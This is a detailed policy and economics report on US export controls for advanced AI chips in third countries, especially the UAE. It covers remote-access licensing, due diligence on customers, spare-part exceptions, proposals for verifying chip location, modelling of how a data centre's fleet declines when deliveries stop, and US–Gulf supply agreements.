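Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty would be losing later deliveries. The preamble does not require them to switch off any chips.

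### From the 2009 opinion to the new rule

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not treat the rental of computing power as an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a customer who uses a remote computer receives no hardware. If the customer also cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology, only the results leave the data centre.

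After 2023, a supplier needed a licence to deliver one H100 to a Chinese company's office in Malaysia, but a Malaysian data centre could rent the same company thousands of them.

The November rule narrows the 2009 position. BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. It controls the delivery of the chips and later changes in their use, and both controls depend on who will rent the chips. Below the threshold, the 2009 position still largely holds.

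The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Operators must now ask BIS to interpret a text written by other parts of the government.

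### A UAE operator with a large Chinese tenant

A hypothetical Abu Dhabi company is on the July 2026 list of approved entities. It runs 20,000 GB300s in one data centre and has ordered 10,000 more for Emirati customers. Since September 2026 it has rented 500 of its chips to the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, which uses them to train driving software.

The tenant has access to 500 × 60,000 = 30 million TPP, two and a half times the threshold. Its ultimate parent is in China, and driving software is not a recommender system. The operator therefore must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep providing the service.

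The operator's place on the approved list does not exempt it from the new remote-access control. That control is in section 744.24 of the EAR, and according to the Federal Register notice of the July rule, approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in part 744. The same applies to American companies on the list, such as Microsoft and Oracle. The November rule exempts American companies from its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but the preamble gives no such exemption from the remote-access control.

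The operator's larger problem is its order for 10,000 more chips, which would expand the data centre by 50 per cent. The control covers items for use in a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, and the preamble does not limit this to the chips those companies will use. On a literal reading, the supplier now needs a licence for the whole order, even though the new chips are for Emirati customers and the Chinese tenant has only 2.5 per cent of the installed chips. This could delay the expansion.

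If BIS refused the licence, the operator would have to choose between keeping its tenant and receiving future deliveries. Its other customers would keep their present service either way, but they might have to wait for additional capacity if the operator kept the tenant.

### Did the UAE rule remove the limits on Chinese access?

Critics of the July rule argued in August 2026 that it had removed the limits on Chinese remote access to chips in the UAE. This was largely correct at the time, because BIS had ended licences for approved entities and so given up the chance to set conditions on who may use the chips. The remaining end-use controls covered matters such as weapons, not renting out computing power.

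The July rule may have lifted licence conditions on chips already in the country. Under a general provision of the EAR, such conditions stop binding the exporter and the recipient once the goods could be exported to the same place without a licence. G42's first chips arrived under licence before July, so any conditions on remote access to them appear to have ended when G42 joined the list.

The November rule fills most of this gap. The criticism is no longer correct for large Chinese customers, but it still partly applies to smaller ones, because an approved entity can provide a Chinese company with up to 12 million TPP, or 200 GB300s, without a licence under this control. BIS may also approve larger amounts case by case.

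### What operators must find out about their customers

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. This is broader than the licensing test, which depends on the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent. For example, a data centre would have to identify a Chinese minority shareholder in a Saudi customer even if that shareholding did not trigger a licence requirement.

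The rules also cover indirect access. If an Abu Dhabi operator rents 1,000 GB300s to a cloud company that resells the capacity, the operator needs to know whether the final users are Chinese. It will probably have to write this requirement into its contracts and ask the reseller for regular reports.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Cloud providers already record much of the necessary information, mainly for billing: the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the network connections for each customer. An operator can multiply the number of chips by their total processing performance (TPP) to see which customers are near the threshold. But each provider's records cover only its own service, and they don't show who owns the customer.

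The exemption for recommender systems is harder to check, because it depends on what the customer runs. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic. This helps to distinguish training from other computing, but the software was not tested on whether a job trains a shopping recommender or a language model, so operators will have to rely partly on what customers tell them.

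For an ordinary Emirati customer, these duties mainly mean more paperwork and perhaps a slower start, but they do not slow a chatbot that is already running. A customer with a complicated ownership structure may have to wait while the operator investigates.

### Security and reporting conditions

Buyers that still need licences face further obligations after delivery. The Commerce Department did not detail the conditions when it announced the November 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain, but other BIS programmes give an idea of what such conditions involve.

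The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required data centres with validated status to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The Bureau of Industry and Security also planned requirements for ownership, staff, supply chains and protection against attacks specific to AI. In January 2026 the bureau made know-your-customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for licences to export H200-class chips to China.

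Such conditions affect the daily running of a data centre. The operator may have to vet engineers before they enter a server hall, keep inventories and report on customers to an American agency. A government that wants a sovereign AI system may find the reporting harder to accept than the cost of guards.

A breach can also make it unlawful for the operator to run its installed chips, even if they still work. The EAR bars anyone who knows of a violation from servicing, using, storing or selling the items involved.

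In May 2026, BIS gave genuine data-centre operators an assurance that limits this risk, but only for now. According to Crowell & Moring, the assurance covers only activities that otherwise comply with the EAR.

The November rule has added some uncertainty. Morrison Foerster describes its assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users as "significant but contestable". If BIS decided that some of those deployments had broken the rules when they began, the ban on using and servicing the chips could apply. Operators can still raise this in their comments on the rule.

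### Spare parts, repairs and updates

When an accelerator fails, its replacement is legally a new export. An approved entity in the UAE can receive it without a licence, but a company in Riyadh needs a licence or an exception.

The EAR have an exception for replacement parts (RPL), which BIS has kept available for advanced chips. It lets a supplier replace a defective part one for one if the original equipment was exported lawfully. The new part must not improve the machine's performance, so an operator cannot use the exception to replace an H100 with a GB300. The operator also cannot use it to stockpile spares for future failures. A licence for the original equipment can exclude the exception by requiring a separate licence for each later part.

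An operator outside the approved list can often get a part replaced, but only after it fails. An operator that wants spare accelerators in stock should include them in its original licence application. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a broader authorisation, under which a trusted data centre could receive the items it needed from the American control list, including accelerators, without a separate licence for each shipment.

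The rules for firmware, drivers and technical knowledge again depend on the operator. The exemption for approved entities includes software and technology linked to the chips. Other operators can use an exception called TSU, which covers the minimum information and software needed to install, run and repair lawfully exported equipment. It also covers updates that correct errors without adding new capabilities. Software that a company publishes for anyone to download is generally outside the EAR, although some encryption software is not.

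The distinction between corrections and improvements affects which updates AI systems can receive under the exception. A security fix for a driver easily qualifies, but a new software release that lets old chips run a new type of model may not if the supplier provides it only to selected customers.

G42 and Core42 could face these differences from 7 April 2027. If their approval lapses, their installed chips will keep working and they will probably still receive software corrections under TSU. But they will need RPL or a licence to replace an accelerator, and a licence to stock spares.

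The remote-access control is broader because it also covers software and technology associated with the chips. Licence exceptions generally do not override end-use controls unless the regulations expressly allow it. A data centre with a large, unlicensed Chinese tenant could therefore have trouble obtaining updates and replacement accelerators as well as new servers, which would gradually affect service for its other customers.

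### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Suppliers and BIS usually learn where a chip is from shipping papers, inspections and the buyer's statements, none of which continuously shows whether the chip is still there. Members of Congress want better evidence, mainly because smugglers have taken chips to China through other countries.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. It was not yet law as of 9 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill included the act and was headed to the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers still to come. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses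 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and the negotiated text may differ. The committee's version gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. If the president signed that version in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027. The mechanism would have to show, as reliably as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that were feasible when the law took effect.

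The mechanism need not be part of the chip, despite its name. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes periodic audits of the buyer's premises. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists statements by the buyer and location signals from the chip as other options. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections at regular intervals give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The objection is fair because the text does not require surprise visits.

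A location signal, or ping, could work like this:

1. A trusted server near the data centre sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal's round trip to the chip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the sender. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

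People disagree about whether manufacturers are ready to meet the bill's tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet them. According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster and the association have opposing interests in the bill. The basic technique is simple, but its reliability across hundreds of thousands of chips is uncertain.

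For an operator in the Gulf, a ping would use almost none of the chip's computing power, but it would need a connection to the outside. A defence ministry that keeps its AI system off the internet would have to open a connection or accept inspections instead. The operator would also need to know what happens if a network fault causes a check to fail. The quoted provisions concern verification and do not require a chip to shut itself down.

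The March wording applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so chips that stay with the same owner for the same use would probably not need a new mechanism. Selling old servers to another company in the same country could bring them under the law.

Location checks also would not enforce the remote-access rule, because they show that a chip is in Abu Dhabi but not whether a company in Shanghai is using it.

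### What the hardware can verify or enforce today

Most of the tools that work now belong to the data centre rather than the chip. Ansari rates the main ways of monitoring as follows:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and hardware records | Which customer used which chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable now for rough estimates |
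| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if the operator and users cooperate |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips, who owns the customer and what they are for | Near-term; mainly needs coordination between providers |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research and development |

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. But its designers intended them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for controlling an uncooperative owner.

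Researchers have proposed stronger designs. In one, thousands of security circuits across the chip would each hold a usage allowance that falls with every authorised calculation. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator to check everything going in and out. Nobody has yet published how much this would slow the accelerator down.

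At present, the United States can stop the next delivery of chips to a third country, but operators there can keep running the chips they have. If chips needed a new usage allowance every few months, the issuer could also stop an existing service by withholding the allowance.

No such system is close to deployment. Ansari cites one assessment that found no working prototypes and another that estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips had the feature. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari published the ratings, the earliest date would be late 2031. The March version of the Chip Security Act could not require such a system before then, because the bill limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

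## What happens to a data centre when new chips stop arriving

Suppose an operator in Abu Dhabi has 35,000 GB300s in service, as many as G42's 2025 authorisation covered, and the United States then stops all further deliveries. This doesn't immediately affect the data centre, because the chips keep running and any open-weight models they serve are stored on disks in the same building.

Problems come later, when some chips break permanently, users ask for more computing power than the remaining chips can supply, and competitors in other countries buy better chips. Breakage is usually the slowest of these problems to develop.

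### Interruptions and permanent losses

Accelerators in large clusters fail often, but most are working again soon afterwards. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training runs, calls a failure "fatal" if the hardware needs a reset, a repair or a replacement before anyone can use it again. An operator without deliveries can still reset its chips, but it permanently loses those that need a new part.

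Recent figures for interruptions come from three clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that a group of mostly Korean companies used to train a model. *SAKURAONE* (2026) covers a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs. The table adds Meta's older Llama 3 run for comparison.

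| Cluster | Size and period | Interruptions or faults | Per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (published 2024) | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 419 | 17 |
| Meta, later training job | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | About 10, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| SAKURAONE | 800 GPUs, January to March 2025 | 21 | About 11 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s, 55 days in 2025 | 17 | 22 |

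At these rates, a server with eight GPUs is interrupted about once or twice a year, and most interruptions need no new hardware. In Lablup's cluster, 10 of the 17 failures came with an error code from Nvidia's driver. Nvidia recommends restarting the program for two of these failures, resetting the GPU for six and rebooting the server for two. In the Japanese cluster, restarting the server solved 10 of the 21 faults. Three needed new parts from the vendor, which took days to weeks.

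*Leto* cites figures from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved only 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs. But many of the other failures may not have involved broken chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46 per cent of repair tickets concerned software and 13 per cent concerned the building or its environment.

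Few operators publish how many chips they replace. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives figures for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its staff replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rates were 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s.

The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Those chips were also lightly used at first. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that Delta's H100s ran at about 20 per cent utilisation in their early months. But heavy use evidently doesn't wear out most chips within a few years. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4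 per cent of them had a double-bit memory error, a serious error that the chip can't correct.

### Where the alarming figures come from

Some published failure rates are much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent from the 220 interruptions to Llama 3 training caused by GPU and memory faults. Zeoli correctly objects that Meta counted interrupted jobs, not discarded cards.

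The same article repeats an unnamed Google architect's claim that a heavily used GPU lasts one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this claim to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor, apparently from a paid interview. He contrasts it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and with a February 2026 remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. Executives have reasons to say such things, but their claims are specific and their sources are named.

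The most pessimistic estimate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) studies its 18,688 GPUs, whose problems forced three rounds of rework. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of 2.8 years from that study and derives a loss rate of 0.3 a year. This average can't describe the whole machine, because in the cleaned Titan records that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, 4,220 of 19,319 units had one of the two main types of failure, and the other 78 per cent had neither while in service.

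If a halt also blocked repair parts, some temporary faults would become permanent. The Japanese cluster needed three parts: a GPU tray, a module for NVLink (Nvidia's connection between GPUs) and a network transceiver. An operator could probably still buy the transceiver. Without the other two parts, two of about 100 servers would have been out of service after three months. At that pace, the cluster would lose 8 per cent of its servers in a year, but the pace might not have continued, since 13 of the 21 faults came in the first month.

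IBM's experience suggests that losses could be higher still. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed the vendor's help. Technicians can limit the damage by taking parts from dead servers to repair others. They can start with the least reliable servers. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators left a server out of a job.

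### How fast the fleet shrinks

If a constant share of the surviving chips fails each year, the fleet follows a simple curve:

N(t) = N0 × exp(−λt)

N0 is the number of chips at the start, t is the time in years and λ is the annual rate of permanent loss. An operator with S spare chips can keep N0 chips running by replacing each dead chip. This uses λN0 spares a year, so the stock lasts about S/(λN0) years.

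The table applies both formulas to 35,000 chips, with a stock of 1,750 spares (5 per cent). The columns for surviving chips assume no spares.

| Annual loss rate | What it stands for | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | How long 1,750 spares last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Dead chips only; Delta's rates rounded up | 34,700 | 34,000 | 33,300 | 5 years |
| 9% | No repair parts, or every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run counted as a loss | 32,000 | 26,700 | 22,300 | 7 months |
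| 30% | Stress case from GATE | 25,900 | 14,200 | 7,800 | 2 months |

The table assumes a constant failure rate for simplicity. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) makes the same assumption in its simulator of AI clusters, but notes that hardware traditionally follows a "bath-tub" curve, with more failures when it is new and again when it wears out. If so, a fleet that has survived its first months would do better than the table shows at first and worse later.

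At the 1 per cent rate, temporary faults would take away more capacity than dead chips for several years. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that an average of 3.83 per cent of servers were faulty at a time in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs over 160 days. In a fleet of 35,000 chips, that share would be about 1,340, while only about 1,030 would have died after three years. A fast repair team therefore helps the operator more than a large stock of spares, as long as the team can get parts and help. *SIGMA* (2025) found that, in a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators, the outside company's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly broken servers came back.

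Suppose the present users need 70 per cent of the fleet, or 24,500 chips. With no spares and no better software, the fleet would fall to that level in 36 years at the 1 per cent rate, four years at 9 per cent and 14 months at 30 per cent. The 36-year figure is unrealistic because software support would end long before then. Nvidia's CUDA 13.0 dropped support for the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after the V100's launch, and Google shut down its last P100 instances in September 2026 after nine years. Zeoli notes that failure was not the reason any of the big clouds retired these chips.

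### When demand overtakes capacity

A fleet that shrinks by 1 per cent a year can still run short within months if demand grows quickly. Better software works in the other direction, by getting more answers from each chip. If demand starts at a share u of capacity, it reaches the limit after

t* = ln(1/u) / (g + λ − s)

years, where g is the growth rate of demand and s the growth rate of output per chip. Both are continuous rates, so growth of 25 per cent a year means g = ln(1.25) = 0.223. If s is larger than g + λ, demand never catches up.

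The worked example uses these assumptions:

- **Losses:** 1 per cent of the chips a year, with no spares.
- **Starting load:** 70 per cent of capacity at busy times.
- **Software:** each chip produces 20 per cent more a year, which gives s = 0.182.
- **Low demand:** use grows by 25 per cent a year.
- **High demand:** use doubles every year, which gives g = 0.693.

Only the loss rate comes from measurements. The other figures are round numbers for illustration, and an operator would replace them with its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months, but a government chatbot's traffic won't necessarily grow that fast.

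In the low case, t* = 0.357 / (0.223 + 0.010 − 0.182), or about seven years. In the high case, it is 0.357 / (0.693 + 0.010 − 0.182) = 0.68 years, or about eight months. The next table shows the gap opening between capacity and demand, both in units of one chip's output on the day deliveries stopped.

| Years after the halt | Surviving chips | Capacity | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
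| 0 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| 1 | 34,700 | 41,600 | 30,600 | 49,000 |
| 2 | 34,300 | 49,400 | 38,300 | 98,000 |
| 3 | 34,000 | 58,700 | 47,900 | 196,000 |
| 5 | 33,300 | 82,800 | 74,800 | 784,000 |

After two years in the high case, the operator can serve only half of demand. It would have to set quotas, turn away new customers or let everyone wait longer at busy times. Yet it would be serving twice as much as on the day of the halt, with almost all its chips still working.

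In the high case, raising the failure rate from 1 to 9 per cent brings the shortage forward by only about a month. In the low case, the same change brings it forward from seven years to less than three, so repair parts matter far more for a service that is growing slowly.

Ageing could have a similar effect even if the chips survive. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) assumes that a GPU needs 6 per cent more time each year to do the same work. At that rate, the low-demand shortage would begin after just over three years. The figure comes from earlier hardware measurements and fits poorly with the long lives that operators report, but an operator can easily test it by timing the same job every few months.

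### What older chips cost to run

While the halted fleet stays the same, rivals elsewhere keep buying new generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that power consumption doubled only every 15 years, against 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and about 3.4 for memory bandwidth. If those trends continue, a new chip compares with one from the last delivery as follows:

| Years after the last delivery | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Power | Arithmetic per unit of energy | Bandwidth per unit of energy |
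|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.2× | 1.05× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 2.6× | 1.5× | 1.10× | 2.4× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 4.3× | 1.8× | 1.15× | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| 5 | 11.3× | 2.8× | 1.26× | 9.0× | 2.2× |

After three years without new chips, an operator uses 3.7 times as much electricity as a rival that still receives them for a calculation limited by arithmetic, but only 1.6 times as much for one limited by memory bandwidth, as much of inference is. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites an estimate that the energy efficiency of GPUs in inference doubles every three years, which would mean the operator uses twice as much electricity as its rival.

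Electricity is a small part of the running cost, though. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is power and most of the rest is data-centre space. The six-year-old chip still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Even older chips can serve a fairly large model. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that cost $32,000 in total and was built to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

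Rents are another measure of the gap. On 7 September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H100 in Meta's cluster has 80 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 192, so the newer chip gave only about 17 per cent more memory per dollar. These prices vary a lot. The H100's rent had risen 22 per cent in a month, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same week as actual deals at $2.74.

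Old chips are expensive now because new ones are scarce. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds a second reason, that demand for open-weight models keeps older GPUs useful. The shortage may not last. If Nvidia catches up with demand while one country remains cut off, that country's operators will have to use old chips to compete with operators elsewhere who can buy plenty of new ones cheaply.

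*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) has a formula that combines failure with obsolescence. It concerns data centres in space, where replacing a chip is difficult for other reasons. If rivals' chips improve at a continuous rate h, the output of a fleet over T years, measured against the newest hardware, is equivalent to

(1 − exp(−(λ + h)T)) / (λ + h)

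years of an up-to-date fleet. With a 1 per cent loss rate and efficiency that doubles every three years (h = 0.231), five years of operation are worth 2.9. If h is zero and only failures count, they are worth 4.9. Obsolescence therefore costs the operator about two years out of five, and dead chips about six weeks.

### A permanent halt and a twelve-month delay

Third countries have so far faced delays in chip deliveries more often than a permanent halt. G42, for example, waited up to a year for its first batch of chips.

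For the operator with 35,000 chips, a twelve-month delay causes no shortage in the low-demand case. In the high-demand case, the operator runs short of capacity for the last four months. By the end of the year it can serve 85 per cent of demand, and over the whole year it turns away about 3 per cent of demand. A delivery of about 24,000 more GB300s would then restore the original headroom. If deliveries never resume, the operator serves 30 per cent of demand by the third year.

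A company still waiting for its first chips has a harder time, because it has no service to continue and may already be paying for a building. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, the chip earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and he expects about $12,000 a year after that, for a six-year total of about $101,000. If the same chip were installed a year late, it would miss the $32,500 year and gain an extra $12,000 at the end, so the delay would cost about $20,500, or half the purchase price.

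That example covers a period when rents fell steeply. But between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, so a late delivery would have cost the buyer much less income. A buyer whose order is delayed may also receive a newer generation of chip than it ordered, if its licence allows the change.

During the first months, the operator can't tell whether its chips are delayed or won't arrive at all. BIS has no deadline for deciding, so a cautious operator facing rapid growth has to start rationing capacity, or contract for more elsewhere, well before the eighth month. If the chips then arrive in the twelfth month, it will barely have needed either measure.

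### What a stockpile buys

A small stock of chips for repairs is cheap. At a loss rate of 1 per cent a year, 350 spares would last one year and 1,750 would last five. They would cost $14 million and $70 million at Zeoli's price for an H100, and GB300s would probably cost more. The operator also needs export terms that allow it to hold spares.

When an operator stockpiles chips for growth, each doubling of the fleet postpones the shortage by ln(2) / (g + λ − s) years. That is more than 13 years in the low-demand case but only 16 months in the high-demand case. In the high-demand case, the operator would have to buy another 35,000 chips, for at least $1.4 billion at the H100's price, to move the shortage from the eighth month to the end of the second year.

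Meanwhile the chips in the warehouse earn nothing and lose resale value. At the contract rate of $2.35 an hour, an H100 nets about $12,000 a year, so leaving 1,750 of them in storage gives up $21 million a year. By March 2026, the used cluster in *DumpsterCluster* would have cost $22,000 to assemble instead of $32,000, and the paper finds that GPUs lose value faster as they age. Loan agreements also forbid CoreWeave and two other cloud companies to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

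It usually makes more sense to install the reserve and use it. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Some spare servers stand by, switched on, and can replace a broken one at once. Others run less urgent jobs until the main service needs them, so they take longer to step in but earn money in the meantime. For example, an operator could use its reserve to process documents overnight and switch it to the chatbot when demand rises. An installed reserve needs electricity and space as well as chips. At about 100 megawatts for 35,000 GB300s, a reserve of 1,750 uses about 5 megawatts.

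The right number of spare chips depends on what they are for. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, and estimated that large jobs on such hardware would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to keep running through failures. That is 1,750 to 7,000 chips in a fleet of 35,000. Those chips mostly stand in for servers under repair, so an operator can't also count on all of them to replace chips that fail permanently.

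### Which level of continuity fails first

How long a data centre can keep up with demand for inference depends on how fast that demand grows. If it doubles every year, the operator runs out of capacity for further growth after about eight months. If it rises by 25 per cent a year, capacity lasts about seven years, and the chips become outdated before it runs out. By the third year, a rival with new chips uses nearly 40 per cent less energy for work that depends on memory bandwidth, and the operator's older chips are closer to losing support from new software. In both cases, the operator can keep serving its present users after these problems begin, unless the halt also blocks repair parts.

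Training is the first use of the data centre to fall behind, and it does so within a year. Suppose the operator can train a leading model in three months when deliveries stop. If the computing power that leading models need doubles every six to ten months, training one a year later takes seven to twelve months. After two years it takes between 16 months and four years, not counting gains from better software. By then the model would be out of date before it was finished. Even if every chip still works, a project to build a national model that matches the leaders has lost its purpose.

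The existing hardware would remain usable despite failures. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training despite interruptions. An operator might try to catch up by joining several sites into one much larger cluster, but failures become a serious problem at that size. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Each restart took 10 minutes, which left only 44 per cent of the time for training. They raised this to 80 per cent by letting the healthy groups of GPUs continue while the broken one recovered.

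Adapting an existing model takes far fewer GPUs than training a leading one. In the Japanese project, most further training of existing models on new data ran in jobs that used 17 to 64 servers. Sixty-four servers hold about 512 GPUs, or 1.5 per cent of the fleet in Abu Dhabi. The operator could keep adapting open-weight models to Arabic or to government work for years after it gave up on training a leading model of its own.

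## Securing supply through agreements, ownership and American operators

An operator that stops receiving chips can do little except repair the ones it has, ration their use and wait. Gulf governments have therefore put most of their effort into keeping their supply open by making themselves acceptable to Washington. They have signed agreements with the US government, let American companies run data centres on their territory, cut ties with Chinese suppliers and promised to invest in the United States.

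Each of these measures helps the region obtain chips, but also gives American officials or companies influence over its AI systems. How much influence they have depends on who owns the chips, who runs them, who may use them and who can stop them.

### The May 2025 framework

The US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, announced during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, is the main government agreement. The short official summary, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, states that the United States would "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including a 1-gigawatt data centre as the first part of the 5-gigawatt campus. The two governments would also make Emirati investment in the United States easier and set up a working group within 30 days. The summary does not state a number of chips.

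Two unnamed sources told Reuters about a draft agreement covering 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (Malay Mail, 2025). They said it would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. The negotiators had not yet defined what counted as an advanced chip.

That definition matters because a quota counted in chips allows more computing power with each new generation. A hundred thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of 6 billion, while the same number of Rubin chips have 14 billion. The abandoned Diffusion Rule set its cap in TPP, so better chips would have used it up faster.

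Suppliers still needed licences, so the framework was mainly a political promise. The working group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the agreement. In the State Department's account, which UAE Preferred reproduces, the United States called its commitments "ironclad", including its commitment to provide access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". That condition lets the United States stop deliveries over a security failure without breaking its promise. The two sides also discussed how to make licensing more predictable.

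The framework also limited who could use the campus. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. An Emirati hospital that wanted to use the campus would therefore rent computing power from a hyperscaler or an approved provider.

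The July 2026 rule then turned part of the promise into regulation. It omits the total of 500,000 and G42's one-fifth share, and Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that it has no public limit on quantity. It is more generous to approved entities than the draft was.

However, BIS could quickly remove the UAE's privileges. Most American regulations need a public draft, a comment period and a delay before they take effect. The Federal Register notice relies on an export-control exemption from all three steps, and a notice removing the privileges could do the same. BIS gave Singapore and Malaysia only three days' warning in November 2026.

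Singapore and the UAE both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the UAE's place beside countries such as Japan and Singapore as proof that it is a trusted partner. But Singapore still became subject to a new licence requirement, and the UAE could too.

### American companies as operators

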